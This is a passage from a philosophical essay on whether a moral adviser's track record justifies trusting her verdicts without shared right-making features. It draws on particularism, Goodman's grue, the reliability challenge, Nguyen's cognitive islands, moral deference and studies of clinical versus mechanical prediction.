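Generalists can take encouragement from this. The professionals had all learned by handling live birds, without diagrams, and one had heard that there were more than a thousand types of chick of each sex. A simple description that fitted on a sheet of paper covered all this variety, though the professionals might reasonably have concluded that none could. Dancy's experienced judge, who knows many ways in which a feature can matter and finds nothing common to them, could be in the same position. Horsey thinks that judgements of this sort generally rest on separate cues, even when people feel that they are taking in a whole at once. For example, in experiments that Horsey describes, people asked whether a word named a flower often mistakenly accepted "rows". They were apparently converting the letters into sounds without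 noticing, though most of us feel that we recognise written words at a glance.

However, the bump's shape is only a sign that a chick is male, not what makes it male, and the sexers need only a sign. Berta might likewise rely on signs of wrongness that don't make anything wrong. She may have noticed, for example, that people who are too embarrassed to tell the person affected about their plan are usually planning something they shouldn't do. If the plan is wrong, it is wrong because of what it would do to that person, and the embarrassment is only a sign of that. So even if the marked step requires a pattern, the generalist asks too much in demanding that the pattern consist of right-making features.

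A particularist may reply that what a sign indicates can change too. Dancy makes this point about ordinary evidence in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if I know I have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, its looking red is a reason to believe it is blue. Dancy uses the example to support holism, but it also helps the friend. Eyesight is very reliable even though its evidence is holistic in this way, because hardly anyone takes such drugs. Berta can be reliable for the same kind of reason, as long as the circumstances that would reverse what her evidence indicates are either uncommon or noticeable to her.

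The experiment also shows how much a track record can depend on the conditions behind it. The professionals were right more than 98 per cent of the time at work, but only 72 per cent with the pictures. About half of the difference arose because the pictures included so many rare types. Biederman and Shiffrar guess that the rest arose because a sexer can squeeze a live chick and watch the bump change shape. Similarly, if Berta reached her twenty verdicts after long conversations in which she could ask questions, they are much weaker evidence about a verdict she gives after reading a short message.

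Some judges can also tell when a case is unlike the ones they have learned from. Birdwatchers often identify distant birds by their general look, which they call "jizz". Horsey describes a wading bird that drew a crowd because nobody recognised its jizz. When it came close, it turned out to be a very common species that had lost its tail. The birdwatchers could tell that their skill had failed. By contrast, all five professional sexers classified one difficult picture of a female as a male. It would therefore help the friend to find out whether Berta ever admits that she doesn't know what to say. If she sometimes has, her confidence about the present case is worth more.

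### The wizard

Disease and sex follow regular patterns, so a radical particularist may think that neither physicians nor chick sexers are much like a good moral judge. An imagined wizard seems to be more like one. He answers yes-or-no questions on any subject, such as whether there is a key in a locked drawer, whether a stranger's aunt is still alive, or whether an obscure mathematical statement is true. He never asks for more information and cannot say how he does it. The correct answers have nothing in common except that they are correct. He has answered twenty questions correctly, and we want to know whether to believe his next answer.

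We might hesitate to trust the wizard because we can't think of any way he could get the answers. The correct answers' lack of a common feature isn't the problem. A quiz champion's answers about rivers, operas and chemical elements also lack one, and nobody doubts her for that. We trust her because she has read widely and has a good memory, which roughly explains how she knows the answers.

Our doubts about the wizard should affect how much weight we give to his record. Suppose we initially think there is a one in a billion chance that anyone has such a power. The chance of guessing twenty answers correctly is about one in a million, so after twenty successes luck is still roughly a thousand times more likely than magic. After forty successes, magic is roughly a thousand times more likely than luck, because the chance of guessing forty answers correctly is less than one in a trillion (about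 2^-40). A long enough record can therefore overcome even extreme doubts about whether an ability is possible.

But it can't show which ability we have found. If we think that one such performer in a thousand has an accomplice who secretly finds out the answers, trickery remains a million times more likely than magic however long the run continues, because both explain the successes equally well. The two explanations predict different results once we change the conditions, since a performer with an accomplice will fail when the accomplice is ill. The friend should likewise consider that Berta may be good at sensing what people have half decided and repeating it back to them. This would have given her an excellent record if her previous advisees were sensible, but it would not help a friend who has no idea what to do.

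Even on a radical particularist view, Berta differs from the wizard in important ways. She asks questions and would change her advice if the answers were different. She can point to the harm that the secret is doing. We know how she finds out about these facts, even though we may not know how they lead her to the right verdict.

Berta also differs from the quiz champion, who learned each answer separately and couldn't answer a question that no one had answered before. Berta has to judge a case that is new to everyone. The quiz shows that a reliable person's correct answers need not share a feature, but it doesn't show how anyone could be reliable about new cases without detecting a shared feature. The generalist's best argument concerns how Berta could extend her ability to new cases, which is a separate question from what right actions have in common.

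### Which successes to project

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman invented "grue", which fits the emeralds examined so far as well as "green" does, to show that past observations support conflicting predictions. The definition of "grue" mentions a time, which can make the word seem artificial, but whether a definition has to mention a time depends on which words we start with. *Goodman's new riddle of induction* explains this by introducing "bleen" for things that are blue and observed before now, or green and not observed before now. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if observed before now and bleen otherwise, so "green" would seem artificial to them. One response is that green things really resemble one another in a way that grue things do not. Goodman himself preferred to say that "green" is better entrenched, meaning that people have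 used it in many more predictions.

The friend wants to project Berta's accuracy from old cases to new ones, much as we trust a thermometer that has been accurate in a freezer, a bath and an oven, though the three readings were entirely different. The appeal to real resemblance may seem to help the generalist, because if right actions have no non-moral resemblance to one another, "right" looks like "grue", and we can't safely project it to new cases. But this would be a serious objection only if the friend were arguing that the next action will be right because the last twenty were.

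Goodman's problem then arises for accuracy. We can call a verdict "corrong" if it is correct and given before today, or incorrect and given later. All of Berta's past verdicts were corrong as well as correct, so why should we expect her next one to be correct? The natural answer is that her memory, her habits of attention and her concern for other people won't change overnight. This answer mentions real features of Berta but no features of right actions. It is not quite complete, because the friend also needs some reason to think that the habits that served Berta well in the past are suited to the new case, just as a thermometer goes on working partly because heat always affects it in the same way.

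Laplace's rule assumes that the next case is relevantly like the others. If this means that the same features will count in the same direction, a particularist isn't entitled to assume it. But it may mean only that nothing makes the new case likely to be harder for Berta than the old ones. Suppose twenty-one cases come to her in random order and she gets exactly one wrong. The chance that this one comes last is 1 in 21. So whatever her ability, the chance of her getting twenty right and then one wrong is at most 1 in 21. This doesn't rule out luck, since a lucky coin-tosser is as likely as ever to be wrong next time. But it shows that a run of successes can be informative even if we assume nothing about what the right answers have in common.

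Particularists can accept the assumption in this weaker form if the cases arrive in roughly random order, but often they don't. People may bring Berta small problems first and a terrible one only when they have learned to trust her. A generalist with a complete list of morally relevant features could check whether the new case was of a familiar type before trusting her with it. A particularist has no such list, but neither does the friend, whichever theory is true. In practice, the friend has to rely on rougher signs that a case is unusual, such as Berta herself finding it strange.

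### Reliability without a shared feature

Many philosophers think a belief can be justified because it comes from a reliable source, even if the believer doesn't know how the source works. On a simple version of this view, called reliabilism, if Berta is in fact reliable, the friend can learn from her that breaking the confidence is right. Stricter accounts of testimony also require the friend to have some reason to think she is reliable, and her record provides one. Neither kind of account requires Berta to explain her success.

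Many people feel uneasy about relying on others in moral matters. Sliwa discusses Sam, who sees a child drowning, worries about his expensive new suit, and telephones a reliable friend to ask whether he should save her. Something has gone badly wrong, but Sliwa argues that the problem is Sam's ignorance of something so obvious, not his decision to ask. Asking about a hard case is different. *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* adds that young children must defer to others to become moral agents at all, and that even a normal adult should perhaps almost always defer when learning a moral fact any other way would be very burdensome. The philosopher Sarah McGrath, interviewed for Bio(un)ethical's *Are there moral experts*, also sees nothing especially suspicious about moral expertise in principle, though she thinks it is especially hard to tell who has it.

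Whether Berta is reliable, however, depends on how well her habits of judgement fit the problems she faces. A weather forecaster who predicts sunshine every day is reliable in the Sahara but not in Scotland, even though she is the same person in both places. So the particularist cannot explain the friend's trust by talking only about Berta.

Generalists can build on this. Berta is a finite creature who responds to non-moral facts, so her habits of judgement must sort possible cases, as she would hear about them, into those she would call right and those she would call wrong. If she is reliable, nearly all the actions she would call right are right. Then right actions, at least of the kinds she gets asked about, have something in common that we could in theory state in non-moral terms, namely that they have features that would lead a brain like hers to approve of them. If this argument works,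 a particularist cannot accept that Berta is reliable about new cases and also hold that right actions are completely shapeless.

I think the argument succeeds against the most extreme version of shapelessness, but it establishes only a modest pattern. The pattern may be a long disjunction unified only by Berta's reactions. It has exceptions wherever she makes mistakes, and it may break down entirely outside the range of cases she can handle. Above all, it doesn't explain why anything is right, since nobody thinks that breaking the confidence is right because Berta's brain would respond to it in a certain way. Particularists who deny that there are moral principles can therefore accept such a pattern, just as they can accept that rightness supervenes on non-moral facts.

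### Whether her success would otherwise be a coincidence

Generalists may still object that unless right actions share a right-making feature, Berta's success is a coincidence, and we have no reason to expect it to continue. Philosophers have used a similar argument against moral realism, here the view that some moral facts don't depend on what we think. Schechter, in *Explanatory Challenges in Metaethics*, calls it the Reliability Challenge. According to this challenge, if realism were true, there could be no satisfying explanation of why our moral beliefs are reliable. *Explaining Our Moral Reliability* (2016) quotes Sharon Street, who sees a "striking coincidence" between the normative judgements that are true and those that causal forces have led us to make.

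This challenge applies to realist generalists as much as to particularists. If Berta has grasped a true principle, we can ask how she came to grasp that one, when her upbringing might have given her a false one. Saying that right actions share a feature doesn't answer this, because they could share it without anyone noticing. Generalists do have one advantage, which is that a true principle would explain all twenty of Berta's successes, even if she perhaps acquired it by luck, whereas without a principle it can seem that she needed luck twenty times.

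Particularists can reply that Berta's sensitivity also explains all twenty correct judgements. This avoids the circularity of Dancy's account if we describe her sensitivity using qualities like those on Cullity's list, because we can then predict where she is likely to make mistakes. If she judges well because she is sympathetic and impartial, she should do worse when she dislikes one of the people involved. A perfect record cannot test this, since it contains no mistakes. Suppose instead that she had been right 95 times out of 100, and that all five mistakes concerned people she disliked. Laplace's rule would give 96/102, or 94 per cent, for the next case, slightly less than for twenty out of twenty, but the friend would have a much better idea of when to trust her.

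Even so, this explains how Berta avoids certain errors, but not why someone who avoids them should arrive at the truth. Adding that she perceives what is right may not be enough. Faraci, in *Moral Perception and the Reliability Challenge*, warns that realists who appeal to perception for this purpose must show both that moral perception exists and that it helps to explain how moral knowledge is possible. Ordinary perception helps to explain how we know about the things we see because they affect our eyes, whereas rightness may not cause anything.

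The explanation is easier for people who are willing to accept that moral facts depend on our moral sentiments, a view Schafer (2016) considers. If our judgements are sensitive to the same sentiments, it is not surprising that they generally agree with the facts. A particularist could hold this view and deny that any principle captures what arouses the sentiments. But it would then be harder to explain why Berta is a better moral judge than other people, unless her sentiments count for more than theirs or she is better at telling what they all really feel.

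Realists also continue to defend their position. Baras, in *Our reliability is in principle explainable*, asks what sort of explanation the challenge calls for and argues that realists can in principle provide it. *Completing the Coincidence Argument Against Metaethical Nonnaturalism* (2025) traces much of the disagreement to the argument's reliability condition, which philosophers formulate in different ways, and finds none of the formulations perfect, including its own.

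The friend can act before anyone settles this, because we have assumed that Berta's twenty verdicts were correct. They would be very hard to account for if nothing connected her judgement with the truth, and we can reasonably believe in that connection before anyone can explain it. Physicians had good reason to think that aspirin's effect had an explanation, and they prescribed it for some seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain. Leibowitz takes a similar attitude to moral knowledge. He admits that he has not identified the mechanism by which people acquire it, but thinks the question becomes less pressing once we can explain how particular people know particular things.

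An explanation of Berta's success would still be useful, because it would show which kinds of problem she judges well. Until someone provides one, the friend can learn this only from experience. Physicians who did not know how aspirin worked had to learn the same way which pains it relieved and which patients it harmed.

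## How someone who lacks expertise could check an adviser's record

We have assumed so far that the friend knows Berta's twenty verdicts were correct. But someone has to check them, and the friend went to Berta because questions like these are hard. If the friend can tell that all twenty were right, it is unclear why they need Berta for the twenty-first. If the friend can't tell, the record doesn't help them judge whether she is reliable.

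In 2007 Michael Cholbi turned this dilemma into an argument, which he called the credentials problem, that moral experts are no use to anyone. As Nguyen explains in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Cholbi accepts that moral experts may exist and that other experts can recognise them. But experts don't need the advice, and the people who do can't tell whether it is good. Asking for the adviser's reasons doesn't help, because judging those reasons also takes moral discernment.

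### The missing independent check

In Pierson and Gibert's interview, *Sarah McGrath*, McGrath contrasts moral advisers with weather forecasters. Someone who knows no meteorology can check a forecast of rain by going outside. Similarly, we can judge a cobbler by whether the shoes are comfortable and last, and someone's sense of direction by whether we arrive without getting lost. But McGrath thinks we would have to use our own moral judgement to decide whether the utilitarian Peter Singer or the Kantian Christine Korsgaard is the better moral judge, so we have no independent check. Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, quotes her requirement that such a check be "not itself subject to significant controversy".

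Alvin Goldman asked in 2001 how a novice could choose between experts who disagree. Nguyen illustrates the problem with two climatologists who recommend very different policies and cite complex statistics that the novice can't assess. He can notice which of them always has an answer, but skill in debate is an imperfect sign of knowledge. He can count how many other experts take each side, but only if he already knows who the experts are. Goldman thinks the most promising test is the track record, because anybody may later be able to check a claim that only an expert could assess when it was made. His example is a repairer who says "Your whombulator is causing your figgle to spile". This means nothing to the customer until the repairer acts on it and the machine starts working again.

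Berta's advice to break the confidence can never be checked in quite this way. The friend may later see that telling the secret spared the third person some harm, but whether this justified the betrayal is still a moral question.

McGrath, however, thinks the difference is one of degree. Many people believe that a society with immoral policies will fare worse, which would make unrest some evidence of injustice. Similarly, the friend could ask how things went for the people who took Berta's advice. If several of them mended old quarrels after following it, that is some evidence that the advice was good. But an adviser who tells people to do whatever suits them will also have satisfied clients, and someone who rightly reports a colleague's fraud may lose their job for it.

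### Cognitive islands

Nguyen calls a field a cognitive island if only people with expertise in it can identify its experts. This happens when the field has no test whose results outsiders can understand and no links to another field that has one. Particle physics meets only the first condition. Most of us cannot assess a physicist's work, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can see that reactors produce power. Nguyen thinks morality is probably an island because no other field seems to rely on its results in this way.

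A complete novice on an island would be helpless, but Nguyen denies that this makes experts useless. Cholbi treats everyone as either an expert who needs no advice or a person with no ability, and hardly anyone is that ignorant about morality. Even the friend knows that people should usually keep confidences. Experts also consult one another, as trained musicians do all the time.

In one of Nguyen's examples, someone must decide at once whether to report a student for plagiarism. He trusts Samantha because she quickly reaches the same conclusions that he takes a month to reach. In another, someone who often misjudges what is racially offensive asks Jed about a Halloween costume. He can't assess Jed's judgement about race, but he has found that Jed judges other moral matters well, so he takes Jed's advice and wears a different costume.

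Trusting Jed means inferring from his reliability in cases one can check that he is also reliable in cases one can't. Nguyen acknowledges that this assumes the parts of morality are not isolated from one another. Generalists can defend the assumption by saying that the same principles apply throughout. Particularists have to appeal to Jed's qualities, such as his attentiveness, which give less assurance if people need special experience to judge questions about race.

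### What agreement measures

The simplest way for a novice to check an adviser against his own judgement is to count how often they agree. Suppose that the novice is right about 70 per cent of yes-or-no questions, the adviser is right about 95 per cent, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right (0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665) or both are wrong (0.30 × 0.05 = 0.015), which is 68 per cent of the time. A flatterer who copies the novice's answers agrees with him every time but is right only 70 per cent of the time, so a novice who ranks advisers by agreement will place the flatterer above the more accurate adviser.

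The trouble comes from copying. If an adviser is right with probability p and makes errors independently of a novice who is right 70 per cent of the time, the two agree with probability 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), or 0.3 + 0.4p. This increases with p, so a novice who is right more than half the time will rank independent advisers correctly if he considers enough cases. If he is right only 30 per cent of the time, the probability of agreement is 0.7 − 0.4p, and he will rank them in reverse order.

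| Adviser | How often she is right | Agreement with a novice who is right 70% of the time | Agreement with a novice who is right 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect adviser | 100% | 70% | 30% |
| Good adviser | 95% | 68% | 32% |
| Coin-tosser | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Bad adviser | 5% | 32% | 68% |
| Flatterer | As often as the novice | 100% | 100% |

The last column illustrates what Nguyen calls a runaway echo chamber. People whose moral judgement is bad enough will choose advisers who share their errors, and those advisers will make them more confident. Nguyen emphasises that this can happen to people who are neither lazy nor dishonest, because they are sensibly checking their opinions with people they have reason to trust. Trusting everyone equally would avoid this, but in computer models that Nguyen describes, it worked only on the implausible assumption that more confident people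 are more often right.

Even a novice with fairly good judgement needs a long record. Over twenty questions, a perfect adviser would agree with him about fourteen times on average, but someone answering by coin toss has about a 6 per cent chance of agreeing with him at least that often. He would also be wrong to count every disagreement against the adviser. When he and the good adviser disagree, she is right 89 per cent of the time (0.285/0.32), so he would mostly be penalising her for his own mistakes.

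An independent adviser's agreement is valuable, however. When the good adviser and the novice agree, they are right about 98 per cent of the time, but when the flatterer agrees with the novice, the novice is no more likely to be right than he was before. In one of Nguyen's examples, someone asks a friend whether a spouse's remark really was hurtful. The answer helps only if the friend would have been willing to say no.

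Someone without moral expertise can expose a flatterer by concealing their own opinion or pretending to hold the opposite one. It is much harder for them to recognise an adviser who sincerely shares their mistakes, perhaps because she had the same upbringing. She isn't copying their opinions, so concealing them won't reveal the problem.

### What changes without principles

A generalist may suggest that the friend ask Berta for her principle. In *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, Cholbi (2018) argues that experts must use the correct moral theory because people consult them mainly when their own moral assumptions have failed, and so need to hear why the advice is right.

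Dien Ho points out that we regard physicists as experts even though their two most fundamental theories, quantum mechanics and general relativity, are incompatible. Cholbi replies that scientists can often agree on the observations while disagreeing about theory, but people who need a moral expert are unsure of the moral equivalent of the observations, such as whether a certain act is wrong. He adds that a moral theory has to explain why acts are right or wrong, whereas a scientific theory may only need to make correct predictions. This makes a good case that moral inquiry needs theory, but the friend only needs Berta's advice to be correct, not a theory that explains why it is.

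Cholbi argues that advisers must give other people good reason to trust them. He thinks an expert of the kind Dancy describes might know a great deal and still fail to do this. She couldn't justify her advice by citing a principle. She also couldn't easily argue from generalisations and counterexamples, because any consideration she mentioned might count differently in another case. Her knowledge would be "opaque" to the people who needed it. Cholbi doesn't claim to have refuted particularism, since particularism may be true and there may be no moral experts.

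Principles make an adviser easier to test. Suppose Berta tells a friend that a confidence never binds us if keeping it harms someone else. The friend can apply this to easier cases. If a colleague confides that she is applying for a job, keeping quiet may slightly harm a rival who would have prepared harder had he known, yet we should surely keep quiet. So the principle is false as it stands, and the friend has discovered this without being an expert. The friend can run many such tests on a principle, but hardly any on a bare verdict about one secret.

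An adviser can state a false principle and apply it consistently. Singer and Korsgaard both have well-developed theories, and at most one of the theories can be right. Cholbi suggests distrusting advisers who contradict themselves, can't say why they treat similar cases differently, or can't answer simple objections. He admits that followers of rival theories may do equally well on these tests.

The friend can still use Cholbi's tests if particularism is true, but they are weaker. Suppose Berta told one person to keep a secret and another to reveal one, and the cases look alike. Particularists accept supervenience, so they must agree that there is a difference, and the friend can ask what it is. But any two cases differ in countless ways, so a fraud can always name one, and the friend would then have to judge whether it mattered. Defeasible generalisations help because, if breaking a confidence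 is usually wrong, Berta owes the friend an explanation whenever she recommends it.

McGrath sees no obstacle to moral expertise if particularism is true, since Aristotle's practically wise person simply recognises what is right in each situation. She leaves open whether such a person would be harder to identify than someone good at balancing principles.

### Recognising a reason and coming round to it

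People can often recognise a good reason they would not have found themselves. Berta might ask whether the person who confided the secret knew that it would harm someone. The friend had not thought of this, but immediately sees that it matters. Nguyen gives the similar example of an academic adviser whose new arguments regularly lead a student to revise his views. The student still relies on his own judgement, but because the better arguments keep coming from the adviser, he can reasonably conclude that the adviser is the better judge.

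This test suits particularism because the friend can see that something matters in this case without supposing that it matters in every case. But a persuasive adviser can make a bad reason look good, so it is worth checking whether the reason still seems good a month later.

McGrath has proposed a test based on past disagreements. If you and I have disagreed before, and I have usually come to accept your view after further reflection or experience, I may reasonably think you are more likely to be right about our present disagreements. Because this test counts only disagreements, it avoids the main flaw in counting agreements, which is that a flatterer who never disagrees would score well.

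In the earlier example, the novice disagrees with the good adviser on about 32 of 100 questions. Suppose he reconsiders these questions a year later, without her help, and three-quarters of his new answers are right. He will side with her on about 22 of the 32. With a coin-tosser, he would have about 50 disagreements and come round on only 20. The test therefore clearly favours the better adviser, but it requires the novice's judgement to improve. If only half of his new answers were right, he would come round to each adviser in half of their disagreements. A member of a cult may also come round to the leader's opinions one after another, so it matters what changed the person's mind.

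Pierson and Gibert asked McGrath whether we could apply the same test to historical figures. Jeremy Bentham was ahead of his time about animals, and John Stuart Mill about women, and both were utilitarians. McGrath agreed that this counts in favour of utilitarianism, though we would have to compare the records of Kantians and others. But we would be judging all these records by present-day opinion, so we couldn't use this test to find out whether present-day opinion is right.

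### Several advisers, and what they stand to gain

The friend could also consult other people. If three advisers are each right 70 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, then when all three give the same answer, that answer is right about 93 per cent of the time (0.343/0.370). The friend does not need a principle to compare their answers. McGrath says that if moral philosophers had a breakthrough and all came to agree, we might think we could tell who the experts were, but at present they disagree.

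Agreement is much weaker evidence when people share the same sources of error. Sherman considers the worry that most people in the past may have found slavery acceptable, and replies that the surviving views are mostly those of the powerful, who were the most likely to benefit from it. He also resists McGrath's earlier view that, on controversial moral questions, we have no more reason to suspect error in our opponents than in ourselves. If everyone's judgement deserved equal weight, Sherman would have to become highly confident that human cloning is wrong, because a large majority of Americans told Gallup that it was.

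McGrath has since conceded that abolitionists had good reason to think their opponents less reliable, because considerable financial interests in the slave trade distorted those opponents' judgement. We have no independent check that money distorts moral judgement in particular, but, as Sherman points out, we know that it distorts other kinds. Sinhababu, in *The reliable route from nonmoral evidence to moral conclusions*, proposes more generally that we measure how often different psychological processes produce true beliefs, and use the results to estimate how likely the moral beliefs from each process are to be true.

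The friend can do something similar informally by checking whether Berta stands to gain from her advice, was exhausted when she gave it, or is mistaken about who knows the secret. None of these checks requires moral expertise. But they are better at revealing reasons for distrust than reasons for trust, because a rested, well-informed and disinterested person can still have bad moral judgement.

### Easy cases as a test

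We can test a calculator by giving it sums whose answers we know. Sreenivasan (2015), in *A Plea for Moral Deference*, suggests a similar test for particular virtues. Anyone who has the concept of kindness, expert or not, knows that it is kind to help an old lady across the street. So we can identify people who are unusually reliable about kindness by noticing who most reliably does such plainly kind things. Sreenivasan thinks we may then trust them about less obvious questions of kindness, because the same sorts of considerations are involved.

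A case that is easy to judge in a classroom can still be a useful test in practice, because it can be hard to notice in a busy street that somebody needs help. Observing what people do therefore reveals more than asking them what they would do.

Holism makes the inference from easy to hard cases more difficult for a particularist. A generalist also has to worry about it if the hard case involves a principle that the easy ones did not. Sreenivasan limits the inference to a single virtue, and thinks it is less reasonable to infer that someone who is reliable about one virtue will be reliable about another. He also thinks it is harder to judge what is right overall than what a single virtue requires, since one may have to resolve conflicts between considerations. The friend faces such a conflict, between loyalty to one person and concern for another. Easy cases may show that Berta understands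 both loyalty and concern, but not that she can tell which should prevail.

A better set of easy cases would include such conflicts. The friend could ask Berta whether to reveal a secret plan to poison someone, where the answer is obviously yes, and whether to reveal a harmless embarrassment that would make an amusing story, where the answer is obviously no. If she got either wrong, the friend should look for another adviser. Getting both right would at least show that she doesn't apply one rule to every secret.

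### Whether to act on advice one doesn't understand

Even if Berta passes these tests, some philosophers object to acting on her word alone. McGrath imagines a man who would otherwise think eating meat is fine but believes it is wrong because his wife says so. This seems odd, although it would not seem odd for him to turn left when she tells him to because she has a better sense of direction.

Sliwa discusses Alison Hills's explanation, which is that adults have strong reasons not to rely on others in this way because moral understanding is so important. Someone who understands why an act is right can explain why and follow other people's explanations. Hills also holds that an act has full moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right. If the friend reveals the secret only because Berta said to, they may do the right thing without deserving full credit.

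Sliwa replies that advisers can also explain why an act is right, so taking advice may be a way to gain understanding. Even when it isn't, someone who relies on his own judgement when he knows a friend is more likely to be right imposes a risk on other people. This seems the stronger consideration in Berta's case, since the third person has more at stake in the friend's decision than the friend's moral credit.

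Sliwa also criticises the demand for an independent check. We rely on other people's eyesight although we can't test it without using our own senses. And if we can't check Berta's moral judgement independently, we can't check our own either, so the lack of a check is no reason to prefer our own. Sliwa makes an exception for controversial questions. If experts are divided over whether a painting is by Monet, its owner can't settle the matter by believing whichever one he happens to ask. Nor can someone settle whether it is wrong to eat meat by asking one trustworthy friend when equally trustworthy friends would have given the opposite answer. Berta's friend can find out whether the present question is controversial by describing it to a few sensible people.

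Sreenivasan defends deference more boldly, using the example of a man whose poor cousin is coming to stay. The man could pay for a hotel, put his cousin on the floor of a tiny flat, or find him a friend's couch. He doesn't know whether generosity requires him to pay, so he asks Gina, whom he knows to be a reliable judge of generosity, and she says it doesn't. Sreenivasan grants that it would be better if the man understood why. But if he has tried and cannot, he can only take Gina's word, guess or do nothing, and none of these will give him understanding. So the value of understanding is no reason against taking her word. Even if he could and should have worked out the answer himself, his mistake was giving up, and he would have made the same mistake by guessing.

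This argument assumes that the man knows Gina is reliable, and some of the unease about deference may come from doubting that we ever know this. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* explains the suspicion of moral deference by comparing it with deferring to someone no better placed to judge than oneself. If that is right, the friend should feel less uneasy as evidence grows that Berta is the better judge.

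Particularism also limits how much the friend would gain by understanding Berta's advice. If a general principle explained the advice, the friend could learn it and perhaps decide alone what to do about the next secret. Without one, understanding why it was right to speak this time will help less, and the friend may have to go back to Berta.

### Authorities, skilled agents and committees

The friend's choice of tests also depends on what a moral expert is. In *Epistemic Authorities and Skilled Agents*, Bina, Bonicalzi and Croce distinguish two models. In the first, moral experts are authorities who know or understand more about moral questions than most people and can guide others. In the second, they are skilled agents who consistently behave better than most people, whether or not they can explain their decisions.

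One version of the authority model lists six capacities of a reliable moral judge: consistency, sympathy and impartiality, which are also on Cullity's list, as well as understanding of moral concepts, competence with facts and willingness to revise one's opinions. The friend can check some of these without knowing the right answer, for example by seeing whether Berta changes her mind when she learns something new. McGrath objects that, under a similar list of Singer's, students who had paid attention in an introductory ethics course would qualify as experts. Philosophy professors also meet Singer's criteria, and they disagree about all kinds of moral questions.

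On the skilled-agent model, the friend should observe how Berta behaves, for instance whether she keeps other people's secrets. This model suits particularists because it does not require Berta to state any principles. But Bina and colleagues warn that it can favour outdated or culturally narrow ideas of a good person, and conduct is an imperfect guide to judgement. McGrath points out that seeing doctors smoke outside the hospital doesn't make us doubt their medical knowledge. Pierson and Gibert mention that ethicists are more likely than other people to believe in giving to charity but do not give more. Bina and colleagues conclude that there is more than one kind of moral expert. The most relevant evidence for the friend is how well Berta has judged other people's problems, since someone can live admirably and still give poor advice.

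The friend needs only a private reason to trust Berta, but a government that wants experts to settle a public dispute needs what Nguyen calls a public licence, a way of evaluating experts that all sides accept. He thinks McGrath's argument rules this out while morality is an island and people disagree deeply about it, since conservatives and liberals will choose different experts. Bina and colleagues cite a survey of more than four thousand philosophers, most of whom believed in moral expertise. Almost half thought that philosophers have both better analytical skills and better knowledge of what is right on particular occasions. But the respondents were assessing their own profession, so people who doubt its authority have little reason to accept the survey as a licence.

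Advisers may not need such a licence for much of their practical work. *Moral Expertise in Clinical Ethics* says that hospital ethicists agree on many points, such as that patients who are capable of making decisions may refuse any treatment. It also denies that the ethicists' competence depends on whether Cholbi is right about moral theory. Many of their hard cases are hard because the facts are uncertain, such as whether a patient is in pain or is capable of deciding. A hospital can check an ethicist's record on those questions in the same way it checks its physicians' records.

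## Rules and case-by-case judgement compared: accuracy and predictability

Psychologists have compared experienced people's predictions with those of simple rules in cases where the outcome can be checked, such as whether a hospital patient became ill again. If rules usually do better, Berta's friend might be wiser to follow a rule about confidences than to ask Berta, even though she has been right twenty times.

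### Experienced judges and simple formulas

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty comparisons between people's predictions and those made by formulas. Most of the forecasters were clinical psychologists, and the outcomes ranged from academic success to violence (Kahneman and Klein, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, 2009). The formulas used only part of the information the forecasters had, but they were more accurate in almost every case.

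*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined the results of 136 studies of human health and behaviour. In clinical prediction, a person weighs the information informally. In mechanical prediction, a formula or table always gives the same answer for the same information. On average, mechanical prediction was about 10 per cent more accurate. Depending on the analysis, it did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, and clinical prediction did substantially better in 6 to 16 per cent. In the rest, the two methods were about equally accurate.

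More experienced judges did no better against the formulas than less experienced ones. Judges also did worse relative to the formulas when the information included an interview, which is awkward for Berta because she relies on talking to people. Reviews of this research agree that people are good at collecting information and less good at combining it. So Berta's questions may be valuable even if she would do better to use a rule to reach the conclusion.

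One problem with case-by-case judgement is that people are inconsistent. Kahneman and Klein describe a study in which Goldberg (1970) asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The tests came from 861 patients with independent diagnoses. Goldberg estimated how much weight each clinician gave to each of the test's eleven scales, turned the weights into a formula, and tested both the clinician and the formula on new cases. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on. Kahneman and Klein think the only plausible explanation is that the clinicians' judgements varied for no good reason, while the formulas applied the same weights every time.

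This result is more troubling for Berta than Meehl's, because someone could build such a formula from her past verdicts without knowing the right answers. Suppose her considered view is right in 95 per cent of cases, but one time in ten she is tired or distracted and says the opposite. If these lapses are equally likely whether or not her considered view is right, her advice will be right 86 per cent of the time (0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10). A formula that always gave her considered view would be right 95 per cent of the time. But a formula will probably miss some exceptions that she would recognise. If this makes it depart from her considered view in one case in ten, again at random, its accuracy also falls to 86 per cent. The formula is therefore more accurate than Berta only if it departs from her considered view less often than she does.

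Particularists will expect a rule to oversimplify often. Each of Goldberg's formulas counted a high score on a given scale in the same direction for every patient, and holists think moral reasons can't be counted this way. The clinicians could let a score count differently in different cases, but this freedom made their judgements less accurate overall.

### Zamzow's objection to particularism

Particularists have often warned against relying on principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes McNaughton's remark that moral principles are "at best useless and at worst a hindrance", and Dancy's complaint about people who refuse to make the decision the facts call for because it would not fit an earlier one. Zamzow (2015), in *Rules and Principles in Moral Decision Making*, replies that research in other fields suggests that people can learn to use rules discerningly and that rule-based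 models tend to outperform even expert judgement.

Zamzow presents particularists with a dilemma. If they say we shouldn't rely on rules in practical decisions generally, their advice is bad, because rules help us decide better. If they accept rules in medicine but not in morality, they have to explain what makes moral rules different.

The studies had an agreed outcome, so the psychologists could check who had predicted it correctly and use past outcomes to choose good weights for a formula. Because there is no agreed list of right moral answers to use in the same way, we may choose a bad moral rule and apply it with perfect consistency. A person who never breaks a confidence is more consistent than Berta, but may be wrong much more often.

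This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the medical figures apply to ethics. But it doesn't show that judgement is better than rules in ethics, because without an agreed outcome we can't measure the accuracy of either. The friend, though, has assumed that Berta's twenty verdicts were correct, and so does have a list of right answers. If the rule "keep confidences unless someone will suffer serious harm" gives the same twenty answers, it is as accurate as she is on those cases, and unlike her judgement it isn't affected by fatigue.

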